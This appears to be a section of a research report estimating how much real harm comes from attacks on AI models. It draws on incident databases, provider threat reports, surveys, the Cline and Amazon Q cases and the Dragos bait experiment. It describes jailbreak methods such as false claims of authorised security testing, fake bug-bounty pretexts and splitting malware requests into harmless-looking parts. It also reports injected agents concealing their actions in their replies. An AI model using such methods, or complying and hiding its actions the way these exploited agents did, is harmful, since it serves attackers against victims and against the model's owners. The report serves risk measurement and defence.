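The attacker got in through an ordinary security failure. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), a credential used in building the extension had broader access than it should have. The attack failed because a syntax error stopped the added code from reaching the assistant, according to Tenable's *CVE-2025-8217*, which reproduces the flaw's CVE entry. The model never received the prompt, so the case doesn't show whether it would have obeyed.

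In the Cline case, the attacker probably got in through the model. Cline's developers manage their code on GitHub, where anyone with an account can report a problem. On 21 December 2025, they added an agent running on Anthropic's Claude to sort these reports. The agent could run commands, and a stranger could put instructions for it in a report. Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) confirms that this created a prompt injection vulnerability, through which an attacker could eventually reach the credentials for publishing Cline's software.

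In *Clinejection*, the security researcher Adnan Khan describes reporting the flaw to Cline on 1 January 2026 and trying several more times to contact the company. Khan published the details on 9 February, and Cline removed the vulnerable agent within half an hour. It also tried to cancel the exposed credentials, but deleted the wrong one for npm, a registry where developers download software packages. The next day, an anonymous person told Khan that they held working credentials. Khan passed this on, and Cline replied that it had revoked them all.

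On 17 February, someone used the remaining credential to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line program that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent, without asking the user. The altered version was available for about eight hours. Cline says that the intruder delivered no malicious code and that its editor extensions were unaffected. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* adds that Cline found no evidence that user data had been exposed.

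LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) cites an estimate of about 4,000 downloads. That is roughly the program's normal traffic, since it had about 90,000 downloads a week, or about 4,300 in eight hours. The number of affected developers was probably lower, because automated systems also download packages and one person may download the same one several times.

The attacker probably got the credential through prompt injection. Khan had tested the flaw only on a copy of Cline's project. In the real project, Khan found suspicious failures between 31 January and 3 February, before the flaw was public, and called the sorting agent the most obvious way in, but was not sure the attacker had used it. An independent investigation, *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, concludes that the attacker found Khan's proof of concept early and used the injection.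 The AI Incident Database describes the flaw only as "reportedly" exploited.

Even if the attacker got in through the injection, the harm also depended on other failures. Cline had ignored a warning for more than five weeks and then left a stolen credential active. A conventional flaw in the same place could have led to the same result. But the agent let anyone with a GitHub account run commands close to the publishing system, which is a substantial capability gain.

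The small loss is also a poor measure of the flaw's severity, because it partly reflects the intruder's restraint. The credentials originally at risk included those for Cline's editor extension, which had passed five million installations. An intruder who promptly used them to distribute malware could have done enormous damage. The actual intruder installed a legitimate program through a less widely used channel.

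### Jailbreaks used by criminals and spies

Evidence about jailbreaks comes largely from the companies whose models people misuse, because those companies can read the conversations. Their reports often show clearly that an attacker used AI, but less clearly that the attacker needed a jailbreak. Anthropic's August 2025 threat report described North Korean operatives who used Claude to get and keep remote jobs at American technology companies. They mostly needed help with writing and programming, which Claude gives to anyone, so stronger resistance to jailbreaks would have done little to prevent the harm.

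The same report describes a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, and then threatened to publish it. Some ransom demands exceeded $500,000. In standing instructions, the criminal falsely told the model that the work was authorised security testing. This amounted to a jailbreak, and it let one person do work that might otherwise have taken a team. Anthropic did not report how much the victims paid, so the demands are a poor guide to the victims' losses.

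In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code to attack about 30 targets and had broken into a small number of them. The attackers told the model that it was working for a legitimate security company and split the operation into tasks that looked harmless on their own. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in for a few important decisions.

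The spies had to jailbreak Claude to use it this way, but they might have managed without it. They relied mainly on publicly available hacking tools, and Claude sometimes listed passwords as working when they were not. Using Claude seems mainly to have let the spies work faster and on a larger scale. Anthropic is the only source for the campaign and named none of the victims, so outsiders cannot check how much the spies took.

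OpenAI's October 2025 report describes a more common way to get around a refusal. ChatGPT refused when Russian-speaking criminals asked it directly for help developing malware, so they asked for pieces of code that were harmless on their own and put them together elsewhere. A safeguard that judges each request separately has no reason to block any of them. OpenAI concluded that attackers were mostly adding AI to old methods to work faster, and found no evidence that its models had given them new offensive capabilities.

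The theft of Mexican government data is the strongest evidence among these cases that a jailbreak can matter. In February 2026, Bloomberg reported the security company Gambit Security's finding that a hacker had used Claude to attack several Mexican agencies from December 2025. The hacker claimed to be taking part in a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Claude objected at first, but complied after the hacker gave it a detailed plan to follow. According to Gambit, the hacker stole about 150 gigabytes of data, including documents relating to 195 million taxpayer records.

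Claude first refused to help this hacker and then did, so the jailbreak clearly changed what the hacker could get from it. It is less clear that the jailbreak made the theft possible, since the hacker might have turned to a less protected model. The size of the theft is also disputed, because some of the agencies said they had found no sign of a breach. Even an undisputed figure in gigabytes would not measure the harm, which depends on what the thief does with the records.

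### The Spanish data breach

On 14 September 2026, Spain's data protection agency (AEPD) announced that it had received its first notification of a personal data breach carried out with an AI agent. *Primera notificación de una brecha de datos personales causada por un ataque* describes an agent that searched for weaknesses, logged in to an unnamed organisation's system and looked for further flaws on its own. It was then able to alter personal data and view invoices. The account comes from the victim's notification, which the agency had not yet examined.

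The announcement does not establish that anyone exploited a flaw in the AI model. The AEPD cautions that the use of a particular model does not mean that the model or its provider was compromised. The idea of a jailbreak comes from Simon Phillips of the security company CybaVerse, who argues that the attacker must have got round an advanced model's safeguards (Muncaster, 2026, *AI Agent Carries Out Multi-Stage Data Theft Attack*).

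That is possible, but the attacker could also have used a model with weak safeguards or none, or made requests that looked like ordinary security work. The agency didn't name the model, so there is no way to tell. The breach is evidence that criminals can do harm with AI agents, and it should be counted as AI-assisted crime, but not yet as harm from a model vulnerability.

### How many cases reach each level?

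The table places each case at the highest level that the evidence supports. It leaves out the thousands of injections found by web searches, except for Unit 42's individual cases, because the searches overlap and most of the texts are harmless. It also omits the Spanish breach and cases in which attackers needed no jailbreak. The entry for Cline is based on the assumption that the attacker got in through the injection. The amount of money victims lost is established only for the Freysa game.

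| Level of evidence | Cases | Flaw used | Known harm | Who says so |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration: 35 | Entries from 2023 to January 2026 | Mostly prompt injection | None | Brodt and colleagues |
| Attempt: 15 | 13 web pages, reported by March 2026 | Prompt injection | None known | Unit 42 |
| | Amazon Q, July 2025 | Excessive access rights, used to plant a prompt | None known | AWS |
| | Alibaba Cloud, December 2026 | Prompt injection | None known | Alibaba Cloud and a developer |
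| Success: 4 | Cline, February 2026 | Probably prompt injection | About 4,000 downloads of altered software | Cline; LWN |
| | Extortion of 17 organisations, 2025 | Jailbreak | Stolen data; payments unknown | Anthropic |
| | Espionage against about 30 targets, 2025 | Jailbreak | A small number of break-ins | Anthropic |
| | Mexican government, from December 2025 | Jailbreak | About 150 gigabytes of data, disputed | Gambit Security |
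| Measured loss: 1 | Freysa, November 2024 | Direct prompt injection | $47,000, in a game | Brodt and colleagues |

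## What do AI incident databases record, and what do they miss?

Public databases of AI incidents hold thousands of entries, but very few concern attacks on AI models. The AI Incident Database added 257 entries between February and July 2026, and only about four clearly describe someone exploiting a model vulnerability. Scams with fake videos or cloned voices are far more common. The databases can show that a kind of harm has happened, but not how often, because nobody knows how many times people used the systems or how many attacks failed.

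### How an entry gets in

Anyone can submit a report, usually a news article, to the AI Incident Database, and human editors decide whether it describes a new incident. Incidents are defined broadly as any alleged harm or near miss to people, property or the environment that involves an AI system. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 123 named contributors had supplied 4,932 of the 5,866 submissions. Most of those contributors came across articles in their ordinary reading, so the database largely reflects what a small group of readers noticed.

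The AI Incident Database has grown quickly. It added 101 entries from August to October 2025, then 108, 109 and 148 in the next three quarters. By mid-November 2026, it had reached incident number 1828, up 210 from the end of July. The news site Cybernews counted 346 incidents for 2025, according to TechRound. An earlier count found 233 for 2024, 56.4% more than the year before. Yearly totals are provisional because editors keep adding older cases. For example, the Cline compromise of February 2026 is incident 1680, so editors added it after July, more than five months after it happened.

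The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* is mostly automated. A news-tracking service groups articles about the same event, and language models sort the groups into incidents, hazards and irrelevant stories. An incident is an event that has directly or indirectly led to harm, while a hazard could plausibly lead to an incident. In spring 2026, Mengesha and colleagues counted 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, a total of 14,530 entries. By 2 December the total was about 19,565. The monitor therefore added roughly 700 entries a month, compared with about 330 reports a month in 2025, although the 2025 figure may not include hazards.

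The monitor uses the word "hazard" broadly. Of its nine entries for 2 December, six were hazards, and five of those were warnings or advice from public figures and agencies, including Elon Musk's view that AI could end humanity. The three incidents were two copyright disputes and a series of break-ins that used an AI hacking tool. None of the nine entries recorded an attack on an AI model.

The labels can also depend on what an article is mainly about. In one of the nine, a British minister advised people to keep two bank accounts after an AI-assisted cyberattack had disrupted welfare and pension services. The monitor's language model labelled this a hazard because the article focused on the advice.

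AVID, the AI Vulnerability Database, catalogues weaknesses in AI systems. *What Is an AI Vulnerability, and Why Should We Care?*, by Tuovinen and Halunen, reports that it had fewer than 50 entries in November 2023. Some examples appeared twice, one entry contained only placeholder text, and another included a description of a different case. AVID also listed ChatGPT's failure to obey restrictions on wording as a vulnerability. The database may have improved since, but its entries then were a poor basis for measuring harm.

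Two other collections focus on security. MITRE, the nonprofit behind the ATLAS catalogue of attacks, lets organisations submit incidents confidentially and shares anonymised versions with participants. This may bring in cases that never reach the press, but outsiders can't count them. OWASP's generative AI project publishes periodic round-ups of incidents and exploits. The round-ups are selective and include researchers' demonstrations, so the number of entries doesn't measure harm.

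### What the entries are about

Daniel Atherton, the editor of the AI Incident Database, sorts its new entries by theme every three months. The table gives the figures from two editions of the *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), with a few similar themes merged.

| Theme | February–April 2026 | May–July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scams and impersonation | 22 | 27 |
| Political misinformation and influence | 16 | 25 |
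| Errors in legal, press and official documents | 10 | 19 |
| Vehicles, robots and other physical systems | 7 | 18 |
| Privacy, identity and reputation | 12 | 12 |
| Sexual images and harassment | 11 | 12 |
| AI agents and cybersecurity | 12 | 11 |
| Chatbots and self-harm or violence | 9 | 11 |
| Police and other public bodies | 7 | 8 |
| Gambling, pricing and employment | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 109 | 148 |

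Most of the 23 entries on agents and cybersecurity are crimes committed with AI or accidents, such as an agent deleting a live database. Judging by their titles and short descriptions, four are attacks on a model or a product built on one. They are the theft of Mexican government data, a hidden instruction in a Brazilian court petition, takeovers of Instagram accounts through Meta's AI support bot, and a message in Morse code that reportedly got a trading bot linked to Grok to transfer $200,000 in tokens.

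These four make up 1.6% of the 257 entries. The share would rise to 2.7% with three borderline cases: malicious add-ons for the OpenClaw agent, fraudulent accounts used to copy Claude's capabilities, and a break-in at the database of a consultancy's AI platform. The Morse code case involved a $200,000 transfer, more than four times the sum paid out in the Freysa game, though the victim's final loss may differ.

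A count based on incident titles can miss jailbreaks. Someone who got a chatbot to produce sexual images or help plan violence may have had to bypass its safeguards first, but the database's editors group such cases by the harm they caused.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker covers more of the database. A language model reads the reports on each incident and labels its cause, type of risk and severity. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Risk Classification Overview*, 426 incidents, or 35% of the total at the time, involved malicious actors. Of these, 329 (77%) were fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. The tracker has since grown to 1,600 incidents.

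The malicious-actor category covers people using AI to harm others, while attacks on AI systems have a subcategory under "privacy and security". In an older set of machine-made labels on the AI Incident Database's MIT page, privacy and security accounted for 76 of 988 incidents (7.7%), including leaks of personal data that involved no attacker. The language model that labels incidents can assign only one category to each, so if a criminal jailbreaks a chatbot to write malware, the case may be filed under malicious actors. Neither category therefore gives a count of harm from model vulnerabilities.

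The MIT AI Risk Initiative attributes about half of all reported incidents to systems that generate video, voices or images, and Cybernews counted 179 deepfakes among its 346 cases for 2025. A scammer who clones a voice is often using a product as designed, so if such scams double, the databases will show a sharp rise in AI incidents even if attacks on models haven't increased.

### Searches for attacks on AI

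Tuovinen and Halunen conducted one of two early studies that looked specifically for attacks. In November 2023, they searched six collections, including AVID, the AI Incident Database and two general databases of cyberattacks and exploited software flaws. They required a reliable report of a real event, deliberate exploitation of a weakness, demonstrable harm, and a flaw in the AI component itself. Only six incidents met all four conditions. Another 27 met three conditions fully and the fourth in part, and most of those were demonstrations by people with no malicious intent.

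One of the six was a prompt injection that made a company's Twitter bot post whatever strangers told it to. In another, users taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post hate speech. In two more, users evaded the filters of Facebook and TikTok. The fifth involved the largest sum and an older kind of AI. Fraudsters fooled the face recognition in a Chinese tax system and obtained $77 million through fake invoices. The sixth was malicious code planted in software that PyTorch, a popular AI toolkit, depended on. That looks more like a conventional software attack than a flaw in an AI component, so the count of six may be too high.

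Tuovinen and Halunen concluded that the problem was probably small at the time, but accepted that they had missed some cases. They searched the larger databases for words such as "attack" and "hack", which would miss an article that described the same event in other words.

*When Your AI Becomes a Target* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) covers 32 AI security incidents, some from earlier reports and some newly collected. Many happened because organisations ignored established security and privacy practices, so an ordinary security review might have prevented them. For direct attacks on the AI, the paper suggests that restricting access to a system might help. It also reports that published accounts gave too little detail about the company and its application to explain what the attackers wanted.

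Both studies are out of date because they predate most AI agents. The four cases from six months of 2026 suggest that attacks on models have become more common, or at least that the database now records more of them. But the comparison is loose because Tuovinen and Halunen applied stricter conditions. For example, they would probably have excluded the Brazilian petition unless the hidden instruction had done demonstrable harm.

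### Severity from press reports

A database could be more useful for estimating risk if it recorded how bad each incident was. The MIT tracker does rate severity, but it uses a language model that works from reports in the AI Incident Database, which are mostly news stories. If a story doesn't include how much money a victim lost or whether they got it back, the model has to infer the severity from the other details.

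People given the same material don't agree much either. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a trial in which two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently rated ten incidents for ten types of harm, using the tracker's instructions and no outside information. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, which counts as only "fair" on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

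The reviewers then discussed their differences and settled on joint ratings. Several language models agreed with these ratings at least as well as the reviewers had agreed with each other. This is good evidence that software can sort incidents about as consistently as people can, although ten incidents are a small sample. It isn't evidence that the severity ratings are right, because the people and the models all used the same reports, and an exaggerated damage figure in a news story would distort all their ratings.

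### Double counting

The OECD's monitor processes news in a moving four-day window, so it may record one lawsuit as two events if a second newspaper covers it two weeks after the first. It also picks up stories about general trends rather than specific incidents.

Mengesha and colleagues measured the effect for cases linking chatbots to suicide or self-harm in the United States. They found 77 matching entries in the monitor for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general stories.

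The AI Incident Database has fewer duplicates because human editors group related articles. In May 2026 it held 6,173 reports but fewer than 1,500 incidents, according to *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026), so anyone who counts reports as incidents will overcount about fourfold. A single entry can also stand for many people. The database had 12 entries on chatbots and self-harm for 2025, and Mengesha and colleagues used software to estimate that they represented between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm. Nearly all of these came from two entries about widespread behaviour. The number of entries is therefore a poor measure of how many victims there were in either database.

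### Why a rising count may not mean rising risk

Several things besides danger affect the number of entries in a database:

*entries = uses of AI × harmful events per use × share of events reported × entries per event*

The number of entries added to an AI incident database depends on how much people use AI, how likely each use is to cause harm, and what share of harmful events reach the database. Only the second factor measures how dangerous a typical use is. Suppose that in one year people use AI agents three times as much, each use becomes half as likely to cause harm, and the share of harmful events that reach the database doubles. The number of entries then triples (3 × ½ × 2), even though each use has become safer.

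The OECD's monitor had eight entries about chatbots and self-harm for 2024 and 77 for 2025. Mengesha and colleagues used OpenAI's published figures and other data to estimate how many conversations about suicide or self-harm Americans had with chatbots, and how many the chatbots handled badly. By their estimate, the number handled badly rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million while the total rose from about 4 million to 12 million, so the share handled badly fell from about 60% to 33%.

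These estimates are rough because the team had to assume that all chatbots behaved like ChatGPT. Their model gave a 59% probability that exposure had grown while harm per conversation had fallen, a 10% probability that both had grown, and a 32% probability that the data were inconclusive. Even so, entries rose tenfold while harm grew by a factor of about 1.7, so the rise in entries was a very bad guide to the change in harm.

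Reporting changes from year to year. Fifteen of the 148 entries from May to July 2026 concern Kosovo, because Atherton decided to search the local press there for cases that international media had missed. Atherton ran similar searches across the Balkans in the previous quarter. These searches make the database a better record, but the editor rightly warns against treating the resulting clusters as evidence of how often incidents happen. Mengesha and colleagues argue that comparisons over time can still work if the biases stay constant. That assumption is doubtful for a database whose editor chooses new areas to search every few months.

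The number of recorded incidents can also rise while their share of all AI news falls. The OECD notes that this share has declined, but the decline doesn't show that AI has become safer, because the amount of AI news doesn't measure how much people use AI.

Analysts can divide self-driving car crashes by miles driven, but attacks on AI models have no comparable denominator. Mengesha and colleagues tried their method on cyberattacks and couldn't classify the trend, because attackers don't declare what they are doing and failed attacks go unreported. Dividing by the number of people who use an AI agent would be easy, but the result would be misleading if attackers targeted only a few of them. A thousand attacks on one bank's agent would pose a very different risk from one attack on each of a thousand small firms' agents.

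Mengesha and colleagues treat the harm recorded in incident databases, once duplicates are removed, as a lower bound on the true total. For model vulnerabilities, that lower bound is a handful of cases a year. These cases show that such attacks sometimes succeed outside tests, but the true number could be ten or ten thousand.

### What the maintainers want to change

On 14 May 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held a workshop on managing AI incidents. Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, wrote in a summary for NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists* (2026) that incidents in isolation give little indication of how likely they are to recur. He wants databases to use common data fields, measure exposure as well as harm, and label each case as security, safety or misuse. NIST's *AI Incident Management* describes a similar split between one project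 on cyberattacks against AI and another on misuse and malfunction.

Separate labels would make attacks on models much easier to find, but jailbreaks would still be hard to count in a useful way. McGregor proposes treating misuse as a security incident when a hosted model answers a request it is supposed to refuse. Under that rule, every successful jailbreak of such a model is an incident, whether or not anyone acts on the answer. A database that applied the rule consistently would fill up with harmless cases, and its total would be an even worse measure of damage.

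Other speakers wanted better sources. Thompson said in *A Global Perspective on AI Incident Management* that most harm from AI goes unreported, and asked how to move beyond voluntary disclosure and press coverage. In *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice*, Turri (2026) proposed a mandatory federal repository, with first-hand reports that officials could investigate and an anonymous channel for engineers and whistleblowers. First-hand reports could include the permissions an agent had and what the victim lost, which news stories often omit. Such a repository would also make recorded incidents rise steeply in its first years, even if the amount of harm stayed the same.

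Turri also suggested registering AI systems before anything goes wrong. A register would supply part of the missing denominator by showing how many systems of each kind exist. To estimate the risk from attacks, analysts would still need to know how often people attack those systems, and the best source is probably the logs of the companies that run them.

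## How much harm goes undetected or unreported?

Most small losses from attacks on AI models probably never reach a public record, although nobody has measured the share. In 2026, a security company found that intruders were stealing customers' prompts from three AI hosting firms, none of which knew until the company told them. Far more firms report attacks on their AI systems in surveys than appear in public databases. Secrecy explains the absence of catastrophes much less well, because other people would notice one even if the victim kept quiet.

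### From attack to public record

Suppose a small firm uses an agent to pay its suppliers. A fraudster hides text in an invoice, and the agent pays €4,000 into the wrong account. The firm may not notice for months. When the supplier complains, the bookkeeper may blame a typing error or ordinary invoice fraud. If an engineer finds the hidden text, the firm may fix the agent and tell nobody. Or it may tell its bank, its insurer and the police, who are unlikely to publish the case.

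A loss reaches the public record only if it gets through every step:

*share on record = share noticed × share traced to the model × share disclosed × share published*

If half of victims notice a loss, a fifth of those trace it to the model, a fifth of those tell someone outside, and half of those reports become public, the public record contains 1% of cases. These figures are invented, but they show how nearly all cases can go unrecorded without anyone deliberately hiding them.

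### Why victims miss an injection

A thief with a stolen password often leaves traces, such as a login from an unfamiliar country. By contrast, an agent that follows an injected instruction uses its own account and the permissions its owner gave it. If the instruction makes the agent pay an attacker's account, the payment record looks the same as if an employee had requested the payment. Red Canary's *AI infrastructure* notes that agents have broad access to systems and base their decisions on ordinary language, which is hard to validate.

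To find out why an agent did something harmful, an investigator needs the text that the agent read. A log of only the agent's actions doesn't contain that text. A log that also lists web addresses helps more, but the attacker may have changed the page since. Even with the original text, rerunning the agent may not reproduce what it did. Agents also make many mistakes when nobody is attacking them, so "the AI got it wrong" is a plausible explanation, and many investigators stop there.

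The agent's own account of its work may not help either. In every successful attack in the injection competition described earlier, the agent's reply concealed what it had done.

Some prompt injections are much easier to notice than others. A firm will quickly find out that an agent has deleted its files, but it may never learn that an agent copied a customer list or left one email out of a summary. The public record therefore probably overstates how common destructive attacks are relative to those that are harder to notice.

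### Who can see a jailbreak

The victim of a jailbreak usually sees only its result, such as a convincing phishing email or a piece of malware. Usually only the company that runs the model can read the conversation that produced it, as in the cases that Anthropic and OpenAI reported.

Even the company that provides a model may see only part of its misuse. Criminals can split a task into harmless-looking requests and send them to several providers. They can also buy access through a reseller, and the provider may then see only the reseller's account. If they run an openly available model on their own machine, no provider sees their requests.

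Privacy settings can remove evidence too. Many business customers ask for "zero data retention", where the provider doesn't routinely store prompts and answers after processing them. Customers have good reasons to want this, but if the provider later learns to recognise another kind of misuse, it cannot search for it in conversations it didn't store.

### The Dragos experiment

The best recent evidence that AI companies miss thefts comes from an experiment with bait. Moore (2026), in *Three breaches, endless leaks*, describes how the industrial security company Dragos put traceable secrets into about two million prompts and sent them to widely used AI services from July to November 2026. Each prompt contained a unique web link and login keys for empty accounts at Amazon's cloud service. If anyone opened a link or used a key, Dragos could tell which prompt it came from.

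*Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that attackers were stealing data from three hosting providers, in one case since mid-July. In the largest breach, they took every request that Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October, including about 200 planted keys. They tested some of the keys within hours, looked for more credentials and tried to add users of their own. The providers were handling real customers' requests at the same time, so the attackers almost certainly copied those as well.

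The experiment tested whether victims notice a theft, and none of the three did. The leaks were at the companies that host models and required no jailbreak or prompt injection. Because the experiment did not expose a flaw in any model, it can't be used to estimate how common prompt injection is.

Three cases are too few for a precise estimate. Even if providers detected 60% of such breaches, there would be about a 6% chance that all three would go unnoticed. The sample also overrepresents undetected breaches, because a provider that stopped an intruder quickly would have lost little of the bait. On the other hand, Dragos could detect only thieves who used the stolen links or keys, not those who only read the prompts.

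When a link in a prompt is opened, the cause may be security monitoring rather than a crime. Dragos found that one Chinese AI lab's systems had opened the links in more than half of the prompts it received, including about two thirds of those marked for no data collection or zero retention. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) reports that MiniMax, a Chinese developer, later explained that its security monitoring had extracted links from some requests and automatically visited some of them. MiniMax found no sign that prompts or answers had reached outsiders. Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax's models, still advised customers to treat any secret they had sent to three of those models as exposed.

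OpenRouter is a service that passes customers' requests on to many providers. Its *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) links to security notices from three companies but says that not all affected providers have posted one. One of the notices, from the hosting company Together, concerns prompts that leaked in June and July. OpenRouter dropped three providers and withdrew the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints (each is one provider's access point for one model), some only as a precaution. It notified the customers who might be affected, but by 1 December it had not named the providers it dropped. A researcher counting public notices would therefore miss some leaks that the providers, OpenRouter and their customers all know about.

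Dragos recommends that developers put similar bait in their own prompts. Firms could look for injections the same way, by leaving a fake key among the documents an agent reads. If someone used the key, the firm would know that data had leaked, but not whether an injection or an ordinary break-in was responsible. Bait would not reveal an attack that changed a payment or a summary without stealing anything.

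### What firms report in surveys

Surveys can find cases that firms noticed but never made public. They can't find attacks that the respondents themselves missed.

For Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*, McKinsey surveyed 759 business leaders from more than 30 countries. Only 8% said their organisation had experienced an AI incident in the past year, 89% said it had not, and 3% did not know. The survey used the OECD's definition of an incident, which requires harm to people, property, infrastructure, communities or the environment, or a breach of rights or legal obligations.

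Even 8% implies many unrecorded incidents. That figure represents about 61 respondents, who also said roughly how many incidents they had experienced. Taking the lowest number in each answer band (one for "1–2", three for "3–5" and so on) gives a total of nearly 200. The AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents worldwide in 2024. Organisations in one small sample are very unlikely to have accounted for most of them, so the database must have missed many incidents that firms knew about. But the survey counted all kinds of AI incident, so it doesn't show how many were attacks.

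Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found the same 8% a year later. Among the affected organisations, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. The report presents this as an increase in incidents, but the evidence for that is weak. The share with ten or more fell from 11% to 8%, and taking the lowest number in each range, as before, gives an average of 3.4 incidents per affected organisation, compared with 3.2 the year before. The public count of incidents rose by 55%, to 362, though better recording may explain some of that rise.

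In a second survey in the same 2025 report, Stanford researchers and the consultancy Accenture did ask about attacks. They surveyed 1,500 organisations with annual revenues of at least $500 million in January and February 2025. About 840 of them (56%) reported an "adversarial attack" in the past two years, more than reported any other type of incident. The AI Incident Database has fewer than 400 entries of all kinds for 2023 and 2024 combined.

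However, respondents could tick "adversarial attack" even if the attack failed. A bank whose fraud detector blocked a forged document could reasonably tick it, and so could a firm whose chatbot refused a rude request. The term also covers attacks on older kinds of AI, such as spam filters and face recognition. Comparing these answers with a database of harm therefore exaggerates the number of missing cases.

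The choice of firms may also have raised the figure. *Responsible AI in the Global Context* (2024), which describes the first round of the survey, says that round focused on companies that had identified specific AI risks or expected regulation within five years. Such companies are more likely than others to look for attacks and to identify them as attacks. If the second round used the same approach, 56% is too high for large firms in general.

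In Infosys' *Responsible Enterprise AI in the Agentic Era*, 95% of 1,500 senior executives reported at least one type of "problematic incident" from their companies' use of AI. The question covered two years and anything from regulatory noncompliance to security breaches, according to Infosys' *Responsible AI (RAI) is not just desirable, but essential*. That definition is so broad that the result provides almost no information about attacks.

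The three figures, 8%, 56% and 95%, could all be accurate answers to different questions. Together they suggest that many firms have seen attacks they never publicised, and that far fewer have suffered harm they recognised. A more useful survey would ask firms whether an attacker had got an AI system to do something its owner didn't want, what it cost, and whom they told.

### Reasons to keep quiet

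A firm that admits its agent paid a fraudster may lose customers and create evidence for a lawsuit, and it shows other fraudsters where to try next. McGregor told the NIST workshop that collecting records of accidents and malfunctions is "politically challenging" because they serve both safety and product liability. McGregor considers security incidents commercially simpler, since companies already work together on them. But companies may be more willing to share technical details, which help everyone defend themselves, than the size of their losses.

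Firms that want to share a case face practical obstacles too. Bieringer and colleagues point out that an attack is hard to reproduce without access to the model or its data, which companies usually keep secret as intellectual property. It can also be unclear who is responsible for the flaw. In the invoice example, the firm could blame the agent's maker, who could blame the developer of the underlying model.

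There are also few places to send a report. Of the nine collections that Bieringer and colleagues compared in 2025, five relied on public material such as news stories and research papers. Three accepted direct submissions, and only one used anonymous reports. Outside researchers who know of a flaw may be bound by non-disclosure agreements.

Model providers choose which cases of misuse to publish. A dramatic case that ends with a banned account makes the provider look vigilant, while a case discovered only after a victim complained is embarrassing. The published cases are therefore good evidence that certain kinds of misuse happen, but poor evidence of how often. A provider could correct much of this bias by publishing yearly totals of known cases, including how many it learned about from others.

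Security companies publicise attacks to attract customers, and independent researchers do so to build their reputations. Publicity can also get a flaw fixed, as it did at Cline. But both groups mostly publicise new or striking attacks, so they are unlikely to report a firm's €4,000 loss if many others have already lost money in the same way.

### What the law requires

California, the European Union and New York have passed laws that require AI companies to report certain incidents. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice adds detailed reporting deadlines for developers of the most capable general-purpose models.

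| Rule | Start date | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Catastrophic harm; death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control; some deception of the developer by a model | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | California's Office of Emergency Services | Anonymised yearly summary, from 2027 |
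| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with fines possible a year later | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No routine publication of reports |
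| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Originally 2 August 2026; later under a proposed delay | Same as above | 2 to 15 days | National market surveillance authority | No routine publication of reports |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Similar to California's | 72 hours | New office in the state's Department of Financial Services | Annual report by the office |

The RAISE Act is therefore not yet in force. The EU's duty for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, may not yet have much effect either. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules until as late as December 2027 for most of these systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

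California's SB 53 defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The €4,000 loss would not qualify, and neither would the theft of Mexican government data unless someone could show damage on that scale. New York's similar threshold would exclude the same cases.

The EU's definition is broader. A lost payment of €4,000 is probably not "serious harm to property", but an agent's leak of thousands of medical records might well breach laws protecting fundamental rights. The Code also sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model. But Bieringer and colleagues note that the Act defines reportable incidents by the harm they cause, not by their security causes. Officials could receive a report of a data leak without learning that a prompt injection caused it.

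These laws also require reports from the companies that develop models or AI systems, but the customer often has the evidence of an injection. If the firm in the example never tells the developer, the developer has nothing to report. For jailbreaks, the developer usually has the evidence, but the harm is often too small to qualify or happens where the developer can't see it.

Ordinary data protection law is more likely to require a report of an injection that exposes personal data. Under the EU's general data protection regulation, an organisation must normally notify its national authority within 72 hours of discovering a breach, whether or not AI was involved. The Spanish agency learned of the AI agent breach described earlier through such a notification. But authorities don't routinely publish these notifications, and the regulation doesn't require one for a theft of money alone.

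The new AI laws will therefore do little to reveal small losses, even if every company obeys them. They are better suited to detecting disasters and near-disasters, which are the least likely to stay secret anyway. The most useful addition might be California's yearly summary. If it lists no incidents, that will be modest evidence that none of the developers it covers knew of a catastrophe, but not evidence about everyday fraud.

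### Could a catastrophe stay hidden?

Underreporting explains the absence of small losses from the public record much better than the absence of large ones. If each small loss has a 1% chance of becoming public, the probability that five such losses all stay hidden is about 95% (0.99^5). If each billion-dollar loss has an 80% chance of becoming public, the probability that five all stay hidden is about 0.03% (0.2^5). The 1% and 80% are guesses, but a huge loss should be far more likely to become public because it involves many employees, customers, insurers and investigators, any of whom might talk.

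Espionage is an exception, because spies try not to be noticed and copying a design or diplomatic file leaves the original in place. One of the breaches that Dragos found began in mid-July, and the victim did not discover it on its own. A theft of secrets through an AI agent could likewise do great damage before anyone recorded it.

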